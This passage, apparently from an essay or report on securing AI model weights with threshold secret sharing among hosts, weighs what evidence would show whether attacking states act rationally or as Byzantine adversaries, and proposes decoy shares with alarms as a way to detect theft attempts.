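Requiring all seven shares would prevent this, but any member could then shut the model down, and Abecassis and colleagues want the partnership to guarantee its members access. With a threshold of six, no single member could stop the service, and five states could not take the model without persuading a sixth, which would know that the group could expel it next.

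### Observations that would favour either model

If states weigh the difficulty and risks of an attack, they should attack less when attacks become harder or more likely to be punished. A developer could check whether attempts on a host fall after the host introduces two-person approval, and whether attackers move to hosts with weaker security. It could also look at what states did after other governments exposed and punished earlier thefts. A state that kept attacking the same well-defended targets at the same rate, despite repeated sanctions, would be closer to the Byzantine model.

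The most useful evidence about private hosts under compulsion is what happens when a company resists. If a government often withdraws demands that companies challenge in court, a large penalty for giving up a share may help, because it gives a company a reason to challenge the demand. If a government routinely imprisons managers who refuse and reimburses companies that obey for the penalty, the developer should count all the hosts under that government as a single hostile group.

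Analysts could record forecasts of how a particular government will respond to a sanction, an exposed spy or a chance to steal a valuable design, to test whether they know its aims well enough to predict its behavior. If the forecasts are usually right, a developer has some basis for estimating what would deter that government. If they are no better than chance, the state is Byzantine for the developer's purposes, even if its leaders act rationally.

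All this evidence is biased because the most successful thefts are never discovered. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Ten years without a known theft could mean that the penalties worked or that thefts went undetected. A developer could give each host a worthless decoy share that looks real and set an alarm on it. An alarm would reveal an attempt that might otherwise have gone unnoticed, but the lack of one wouldn't show that nobody had tried, since a spy inside the host may know which share is the decoy.
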